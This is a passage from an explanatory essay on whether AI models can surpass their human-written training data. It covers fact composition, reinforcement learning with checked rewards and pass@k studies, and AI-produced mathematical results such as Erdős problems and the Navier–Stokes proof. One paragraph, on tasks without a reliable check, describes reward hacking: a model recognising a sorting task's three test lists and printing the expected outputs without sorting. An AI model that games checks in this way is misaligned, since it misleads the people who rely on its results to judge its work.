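*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* also gives a theory of when a model should learn to combine facts. Memorising 80,000 two-step facts takes a table of 80,000 entries. Storing the single facts takes only 54,500 entries, plus a fixed overhead for looking things up twice. A learner biased towards shorter descriptions should use the second method if that overhead is below 25,500 entries. The model reached only 34 per cent, which suggests that training does not reliably find the shorter description, or that two look-ups in one forward pass require more of a network than the theory allows.

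Later experiments found stricter limits on combining facts without written steps. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, gave each a friend and an enemy, and trained GPT-2 models on their biographies. Some of the people also appeared in text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The best model correctly answered 76 per cent of new two-step questions about those people. For people who had appeared only in plain biographies, accuracy never rose above 2 per cent, even in a model that correctly answered 97 per cent of single-fact questions about them. Adding combined facts about other people did not help in any of the nine ways tested. In a separate comparison without the added text, using a model six times larger did not help either.

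Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause inside an eight-layer transformer. Its lower layers correctly found the intermediate person, but the upper layers could look up a second fact about that person only if training had used similar facts as a second step. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers learn only to turn it into output. Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers made the two halves share parameters, so that the model ran the same layers twice.

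*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) casts doubt on how well such designs would work in pretraining. In its tests, with fewer two-step examples per fact, a standard transformer and a plain looped one each correctly answered at most 1.2 per cent of questions whose intermediate entity had never played that role in training. A special looped design reached at least 98 per cent accuracy when training scored only the final answers. When training scored every token, as in pretraining, its accuracy peaked at 78 per cent on average and then declined, although the model could still recall both facts.

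These are small models in artificial worlds. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* may have got its better result because its test entities also appeared in other two-step examples. Facts from ordinary text may also be easier to combine than invented ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that larger models, including GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts they had just learned, but could succeed when one of them was real.

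Writing out the steps removes much, but not all, of the difficulty. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) found that a model trained to write out two-step solutions could not immediately answer three-step questions. It succeeded when someone split each question into two-step parts, or when training included three-step examples, which raised accuracy above 90 per cent.

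### How far imitation can go

The chess result refutes version (b) as a general rule, but it has not been repeated with elite players. *CHSM8* describes an attempt to imitate such players by further training a base model on the moves of 14 individuals, ten of them current top players. The base model was only about 100 points stronger than Maia-2 set to imitate players rated 2000, so it was probably much weaker than the people it was copying. Further training changed its strength by at most 40 points, whichever player it imitated. Training a model to copy a much stronger player's moves evidently doesn't teach it the calculation behind them.

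A model trained by imitation also keeps the errors its sources share. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Those blunders are common enough among players of that level to be predictable. In a position where more players choose the blunder than the right move, a model at low temperature will play the blunder every time.

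Voting cannot produce an answer that no source gives. If every source gives the right answer a probability of zero, their average is also zero, and lowering the temperature does not change that. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their result is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

Small corrections can still add up to a result that no source could realistically have produced. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps and each source gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. A source working alone would complete it without an error about once in 170 attempts. If the errors at each step are scattered, the correct step is the most common one, so a model that always takes the most common step makes no errors.

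These experiments are mostly consistent with version (c), the claim that a model cannot acquire an ability no writer showed. A model that avoids random slips or picks the right specialist uses abilities that its sources already had. A model that combines two people's facts can produce an answer nobody knew, so it can do more than repeat what someone has written, but writers routinely combine facts too. The models that learned to predict random-number generators are better evidence against (c), because their data contained no example of the method they found.

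## Training on checked results instead of human text

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts and rewards those that pass a check, regardless of what a person would have written. Unlike a vote among sources, it is therefore not limited to answers that some source gives.

### One round of training

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice tasks for models, describes a round of this training. Software gives the model a question, and the model writes several answers. A checker scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The checker might compare the final number in a maths solution with the known answer, run a program on a set of tests, or verify a formal proof line by line.

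The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto standard. It compares each attempt with the others at the same question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the advantage of attempt i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt, since the score covers only the final result. A pointless remark in a successful solution gets as strong a push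 as the key idea, and only over many rounds do the steps that really help pull ahead.

People still write the questions and the checks, or the programs that generate them, but nobody has to write a solution or, in some cases, even know the answer. For example, a program can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying, without having the factors stored beforehand. The argument from a perfect learner assumed that the best possible model reproduces its sources. In this stage of training, the best possible model passes every check, including any that no person could pass, so the argument for a ceiling doesn't apply.

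### AlphaZero and language models

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, is the clearest example. Its developers gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi but no human games, so the skill of human players could not have limited it. It started with random moves, learned from the results of games against itself, and became far stronger than any human player. Silver and Sutton write that it discovered fundamentally new strategies for chess and Go, which changed how people play.

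A beginner at Go wins about half the time against an equally weak opponent, so AlphaZero received useful rewards from the start of self-play. Most tasks lack this advantage, because their difficulty doesn't adjust to the model's skill. If a model attempted a maths problem by picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of writing one particular 20-token answer would be about 1 in 10⁹⁴. Pretraining on human text makes sensible attempts common enough for some to succeed.

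AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems, trained on both human proofs and checked results. According to Silver and Sutton, it began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. People have long disputed whether a human starting point like this limits what a language model can eventually do.

### Counting attempts

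Researchers usually approach the dispute through pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that all 256 attempts fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8 per cent, so pass@256 is about 92 per cent. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, pass@256 is about 23 per cent. Many attempts can therefore reveal an ability that a single attempt would almost always miss.

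Suppose a base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems, and reinforcement learning raises that chance to 90 per cent for 80 of them and lowers it to zero for the other 20.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 72% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

The trained model is the better choice for anyone who wants a single answer. But because of its training, it no longer solves 20 problems that the base model could usually solve if someone sampled enough attempts and checked them all.

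### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions of the same models trained on checked maths answers. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The test problems came from six collections, ranging from school arithmetic to AIME 2024, a hard American contest. They ran similar comparisons for programming and for questions about images, though most of the starting models there had already been trained beyond the base stage.

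The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 per cent at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell steadily.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained models found new kinds of solutions. On AIME 2024, almost all the problems a trained model solved were ones its base model could solve too. For two of those problems, they measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found them typical of what it already tended to write. They concluded that the training makes existing reasoning easier to sample but adds no new reasoning. Six versions of the training algorithm gave similar results, and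 each trained model scored more than 40 points lower on its first attempt than its base model did in 256 attempts.

Guessing could inflate the base models' scores. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On 25 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had reached the right answer at least once but in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. It had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, compared with 23 out of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the base model had a sound solution to five of the six similarly hard problems that the researchers could judge. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

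The conclusion depends on what it means for a solution to be in the base model already. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. Every correct proof is therefore in every base model, in the sense that enough sampling would produce it. Yue and colleagues accept this and base their argument on realistic numbers of attempts. But in that many attempts, a solution with a one-in-a-billion chance would almost never appear, so a training method that made it common would, for practical purposes, have added an ability.

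The finding is also weaker evidence of a human limit than it may appear, because a trained model bounded by its base model could still exceed everyone who wrote the training text. If the base model proved an unsolved theorem once in 10,000 attempts, a proof checker could identify the correct proof, and the base model would have done something none of those writers had.

### Longer training

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) had already reported that reinforcement learning raised pass@k by 10 to 30 points, and took this as strong evidence that training did more than reshuffle a model's existing answers. Yue and colleagues used models from the same project and saw the gain disappear at larger k. One reply is that the trained models had not trained long enough. ProRL, an Nvidia project, later trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, with measures to keep its attempts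 varied. The project reported gains on puzzles where the starting model did poorly.

Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, tested two of its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring task, in which neighbouring points must have different colours, the first ProRL model was right on 96 per cent of single attempts, compared with 12 per cent for the model it was trained from. With 2,048 attempts per problem, both solved every problem. On three other tasks, including a harder version of graph colouring, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

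Across all tasks, the second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Only nine of the 48 were in mathematics, where the starting model already solved most questions and had less room to improve. Longer training can therefore help a model solve new problems, but it did not stop this model from failing on problems its starting model had solved.

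Further training need not cause these losses. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same problem set, once by imitating worked solutions and once by reinforcement learning. At 256 attempts, imitation kept or increased the number of problems the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning led by 40.8 to 36.0 per cent at the first attempt, but imitation led by 66.9 to 55.2 at 256. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. However, imitation requires someone or something that already has the stronger solutions, so it doesn't explain where the teacher's abilities came from.

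### A task the starting model never solves

A cleaner test uses a task on which the starting model fails every time. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such a task from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have read solutions in that language. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

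Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training made no progress because every attempt failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program handled correctly. The model began to improve, but its rate of complete solutions stayed below 0.01 per cent. After they switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, its success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly until the model solved the whole family of puzzles.

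This is the strongest evidence in the dispute that reinforcement learning can add an ability. The model learned to solve puzzles it had failed at in thousands of attempts, and no person showed it a solution. This does not prove that the starting model had no chance of solving them. Its 12,800 failures, from 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, are compatible with an average chance of up to about 1 in 4,000 per attempt. The training method also needed partial credit, which the researchers could provide because a program can pass some tests and fail others.

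The new skill had limits. On a second set of tasks, writing programs that simulate a bouncing ball, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and combinations of familiar features. They mostly failed when a problem called for a different approach, such as noticing that certain starting conditions make the ball repeat the same path forever. *OMEGA* (2025) had found the same limit in mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

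### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that a model can gain a new skill by combining old ones, as people often do. They first taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters. If one operation reversed a string and another doubled its last letter, the model could do either to "cat". Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then taught it to apply new pairs and also longer chains, which it had never practised. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

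In a blog post on the same work, Yuan and colleagues say that a model trained by reinforcement learning only on single operations gets better at those but fails to combine them. They also think the pass@k results came from testing models on tasks that base models already did well, which left little room for new abilities to show.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance with operations on lists and other data structures. Practice on single steps, such as inserting a number at a given position, did not reliably help with long sequences of steps, but practice on sequences helped with both. Single-step practice falls short partly because errors accumulate over a long sequence. The model also has to pass each intermediate result on in the right form, which single steps never require.

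Several other experiments support the view that suitable practice leads to new combinations.

- In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on pairs of linked maths problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 per cent.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Trained models went on to handle more numbers than in training, and to build expressions whose structure they had never practised.
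- *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports large gains from reinforcement learning on combinations absent from all earlier training.

Ma and Anand disagree in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They had models write programs from 119 basic operations on grids. They found that the ability to combine operations came from a few well-chosen worked examples, and that reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to longer combinations.

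In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied what reinforcement learning does with methods a model already has. They used arithmetic problems in which symbols replaced the numbers. Some problems gave the starting number and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One group of models learned from worked examples to reason forwards through the steps, another to reason backwards, and a third to use either method at random. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward-only models at about 50. The models that knew both methods reached at least 95 per cent, mainly by learning which method suited each kind of problem, and none invented a method of its own.

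This could also explain the "aha moments" that attracted attention in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model began to stop and re-examine its work during reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that these habits were already in the model and became more frequent because they helped.

### How many successes it takes

The conflicting results make more sense if the outcome depends on how often a model succeeds before it has learned anything. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured this with small models trained from scratch on text games. In one of the games, a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often players in the training games switched to the hammer at that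 point.

When the switch was common enough in the training games, reinforcement learning taught the models to make it at the right moment. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, no model learned it in any of the 90 training runs. The rewards kept reinforcing use of the key, and the small probability of using the hammer fell by a quarter to a half. Something similar may explain why, in the pass@k experiments, trained models fail some problems they could solve before training.

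The researchers could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won. When they expected about 10 such groups over a whole run, the model learned the switch in one run in ten. With 35, it learned the switch in half the runs, and with 80, in nine in ten. The rule also explained some failures. At a rate of 1 in 232, the standard run of 102,400 attempts was too short, and with four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs succeeded. These were tiny models in an artificial world, and the threshold varied with model size and training details. But the results show that a model can fail to discover something because it made too few attempts rather than because of a fixed limit.

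The same idea fits *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which trained models on chains of four string operations. Models trained directly with reinforcement learning stayed below 3 per cent accuracy. Those given a warm-up on worked combinations reached 50 to 61 per cent with half as much training. Cai and colleagues used a similar approach in mathematics, giving each model a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Their models gained an average of 9.8 points at pass@256 over the base models, while models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning lost 0.5.

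By late 2026, the dispute had therefore narrowed. Plain pass-or-fail training on familiar problems mostly makes a model more reliable, and can reduce the range of problems it solves. Training with partial credit, graded practice or a larger budget can enable a model to solve tasks that it almost never solved before. It is still unclear whether training can produce a method that does more than recombine what the model learned in pretraining. All these experiments used fairly small models, mostly with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and far smaller training runs than those of the leading companies.

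### Experience against human text

Silver and Sutton accept much of the claim that imitating people limits a system's ability, and they think reinforcement learning can overcome that limit. They think that human data in mathematics, programming and science is running out as a source of improvement, and that by definition it doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. They propose that AI systems learn mainly from the results of their own actions. For example, a health assistant would learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate rather than an expert's opinion of its advice, and a system designing materials would learn from measurements of the materials' strength. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect systems that learn from experience to find more efficient ones.

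Krishnamurthy and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson. They think reinforcement learning in language models refines patterns from pretraining, which makes good pretraining data essential for further progress. Yue and colleagues likewise treat the base model's ability as an upper bound on what current methods can do.

The two sides are partly describing different systems. Silver and Sutton describe programs that learn continuously over months or years while acting in the world, but the pass@k experiments test models on short, self-contained problems. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found. The experiments with graded practice suggest how human text might matter less over time. Text determines which first successes are likely, but each success changes the model that makes the next attempt. AlphaProof, with a thousand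 machine proofs for every human one, shows how far a system can move from its starting material, as long as something can check each step.

### Tasks without a reliable check

A program can verify a proof, but many tasks have no such check. No program can settle whether a biography is fair or a legal strategy is wise. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) tries to extend training to more tasks by having the model itself judge how well an attempt agrees with a reference answer, which also allows partial credit. But someone has to supply the reference answer, and a better answer that disagrees with it would score badly. Human judgement can limit the model again in such fields, much as Silver and Sutton say it does when people rate the answers.

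Even an exact check may test something other than what its author wanted. If a sorting program has to pass three tests, a model could get full marks by writing a program that recognises the three test lists and prints the expected results without sorting. Lucky guesses in mathematics cause a milder version of the problem. In the hand check by Yue and colleagues, the trained model answered six very hard AIME problems correctly at least once but had a sound solution to only four. If a training set contains many such cases, reinforcement learning strengthens the shortcut along with the skill, and both raise the score.

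### Rewards that never arrive

Hashes seem ideal for this kind of training. A program can generate any number of them, and a checker can hash the model's guess and compare the result in a fraction of a second. If the hash function is sound, an answer that merely looks right will fail the check.

But the model almost never earns a reward. If the password is a word drawn from a list of a million, and the model knows the list but can only guess, then by the rule from the chest game it would need about 35 million attempts for an even chance of learning. That many attempts are feasible, but they would teach the model very little, because each lucky guess reinforces one word for one hash and doesn't help with the next. If the password is 16 random letters and digits, the model has practically no chance of guessing it even once.

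Methods that made training work on other tasks do not help much here either. The Manufactoria model got partial credit for programs that passed some of the tests, but a nearly right password gets none. The arithmetic problems of Krishnamurthy and colleagues also involved finding an unknown input, but the backward method worked there because every step could be undone on its own. A trainer could start with a version of MD5 cut down to a few of its 64 steps, which is easy to invert, and add steps as the model improves. Unless there is an efficient way to invert the full function, the model would stop getting rewards at some point before it reached all 64 steps.

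If the model can run code, it will probably learn the much more ordinary method of using a short program to guess and check common words. Its pretraining text will have included descriptions of that method, and reinforcement learning would only make the model use it reliably.

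## New mathematics and science as a test

Since 2025, AI systems have solved problems that no person had solved, which would be impossible if the strictest form of the ceiling claim were true. These results are the most direct evidence on whether a system can go beyond its sources. But a new answer can also come from old ideas, a person's hint or a forgotten paper.

### Three levels of novelty

The lowest standard is a new result, one that the training data does not contain. A model that multiplies two random ten-digit numbers will usually meet it, because nobody has written that product down. A higher standard is a new method, one that no text showed the model. The highest is a result that experts had tried and failed to reach. Such a result may still contain no new method, because experts can fail for decades even when every method they need is in print.

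To show that a result is new, testers can pick a problem that specialists regard as open and a model whose training ended before anyone solved it. To show that a method is new, specialists have to read the proof and look for each idea in earlier work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) warns that this takes time, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed. The papers, partial results and prizes attached to a problem show how hard experts have tried to solve it.

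A forgotten earlier proof can spoil the first check. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed.

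Human help is harder to detect, because people can choose a promising problem, suggest an approach and throw away bad attempts before they announce the model's answer. They also tend to leave failures out of their announcements. When OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, Willison (2026) noted that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each but did not reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

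The proof may also be wrong, so many developers now use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Someone still has to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about.

### The doubt before 2025, and AlphaEvolve

The lack of discoveries used to be a strong argument for critics. A person who remembered even a small part of what a language model has read would probably notice connections that specialists had missed, yet models had found almost nothing. Patel put this to several guests on his podcast. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, offered an explanation in his essay *The Einstein AI Model* (2025). He compared models to excellent students, who are good at questions with known answers. He argued that great discoveries begin when someone asks a question that goes against what everyone believes, and that training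 does not reward asking such questions.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which made more modest discoveries. Language models propose changes to a computer program, software runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Anyone can check the new method by expanding the formulas.

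Only some problems allow this kind of scoring. One was the Jacobian conjecture, that a map given by polynomials has an inverse also given by polynomials if a certain determinant is a non-zero constant. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved it in July 2026 with the help of one of the company's models. He presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, which, like the solution to a hash, is hard to find but easy to check. But most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no single object to test.

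### Old and new ideas in one proof

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. Nine mathematicians then verified and simplified the argument. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), also traces where the argument's ideas came from.

The problem is how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős used a square grid. On a grid of whole-number points, 12 points lie at distance 5 from the centre, including (5, 0) and (3, 4), because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Every point well inside a large grid therefore has 12 neighbours at distance 5. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1, which gives nearly 6n pairs. A distance of √1105 gives 32 neighbours, or nearly 16n pairs. With the best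 choice of distance, the number of pairs is about

n^(1 + c/log log n),

where c is a constant. The exponent falls slowly back towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that for any arrangement of points it must do so. The model found arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. In the simplified proof, that amount can be about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. It is so small that n raised to that power reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, but it is enough to refute the conjecture.

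The construction replaces the grid with points from larger number systems, called number fields. Each field has a degree, which is 2 for the one behind Erdős's grid. An obvious way to generalise the grid is to pick another field and use more and more of its points. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, showed that this only gives Erdős's bound again for every field, so trying it gives no sign that other fields might help. The model instead kept the size limit on the points fixed and let the degree grow.

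| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Replacing the grid with points from another number field | Mathematicians had considered it |
| Finding many numbers of absolute value 1 by sorting more candidates than there are categories | Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument for another purpose |
| An endless series of growing fields that stay well behaved | Golod and Shafarevich; others had already used such series to build codes and sphere packings |
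| Control over how chosen prime numbers factor in those fields | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had published a stronger result |
| Letting the degree grow to build point sets in the plane with many unit distances | New |

The proof therefore reached a result that experts had failed to reach, mainly by combining published tools. Bloom thinks people missed it because finding it required someone to work seriously on the problem, doubt Erdős's belief, keep trying other number fields, and know the relevant theory well. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He considered letting the degree grow, but found that approach "very scary" because it often fails after a lot of work.

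The nine disagree about how much originality this took. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have original, ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them a month earlier to look for one.

Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure the difference. Suppose an expert needs k bits of hints to find a proof, and then time t to work it out. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t. The hint "look for a counterexample" is a single bit, though a surprising one here. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints for this result would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Guth and Katz's proof, which settled a related Erdős problem with tools nobody had expected. If he is right, the result is better evidence of a model's persistence and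 breadth than of a new way of thinking.

Wood also complained that the model's paper failed to cite closely related work. The problem recurred in August. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

### The same problems for every model

Adamczewski and Bloom tested models under controlled conditions. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures from the Erdős list, each important enough that a person's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. None had a known solution in August 2026. Every model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A proof or disproof counted only if it passed a strict Lean check.

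A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved five in all.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets in which every subset has a different sum | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
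| 74: infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126: primes that divide sums of two numbers in a set | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548: trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: growth rates in two-colourable graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. They included 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures, and all 172 failed. Some may have failed because it is hard to write a proof in Lean, where a model may first have to rebuild standard results that the Lean library lacks.

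Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. {1, 2, 4, 8} is one such set, and {3, 5, 6, 7} is another whose largest number is smaller. Erdős thought that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.

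The proof of problem 548, open since 1962, is short enough to outline. The claim is that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on k points, a tree being a connected graph without loops. Astra's proof lists the points in every possible order and counts how often the first point has an edge to a later one. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that if some tree on k points is missing, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives

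m ≤ (k − 2)n/2,

so a graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

These solutions are new results, and experts had sought several of them for decades. Astra's proofs of problem 126 appear to use three different arguments, which would be surprising if it were recalling a single proof from its training data. It is not yet known whether any of the methods is new. Bloom calls his explanations placeholders until specialists have studied the proofs, and says it will take time to relate the solution of problem 571 to the considerable existing work on it.

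### Navier–Stokes and the question of credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The official problem allows this version, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people mean the version without a force.

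About 10,000 copies of the model worked together and found the proof 88 hours after the first copies started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The copies produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or about 13 million each. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, while *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a guess of about one million dollars.

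Much of the strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the two mathematicians combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that reaches infinite speed. Each flow needs only a smooth force, but in their constructions the combined force was no longer smooth. OpenAI's system apparently found a way to keep it smooth.

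It also had human help. OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They moved agents from other problems to this one, gave them the system's own solution to a related problem, and used another AI tool to share useful ideas between groups.

The rumours were about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used AI models, including OpenAI's, to solve a similar problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from their work. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public, but that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) later disclosed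 that one of the pair's unreleased proofs used the same mechanism as OpenAI's Euler paper. The similarity could have come from a leak or from the published work both sides used, and the public evidence does not show which.

### What checking has found since October

Mathematicians mostly believe the Navier–Stokes proof because of the Lean check, but they have struggled to learn from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In November,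 *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) described specialists as still verifying the result.

Also on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects that most of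 the results are correct or fixable, but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or went against expert opinion. They suspected that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when asked. If the mathematicians are right, this would start to answer Wolf's objection that models cannot ask new questions.

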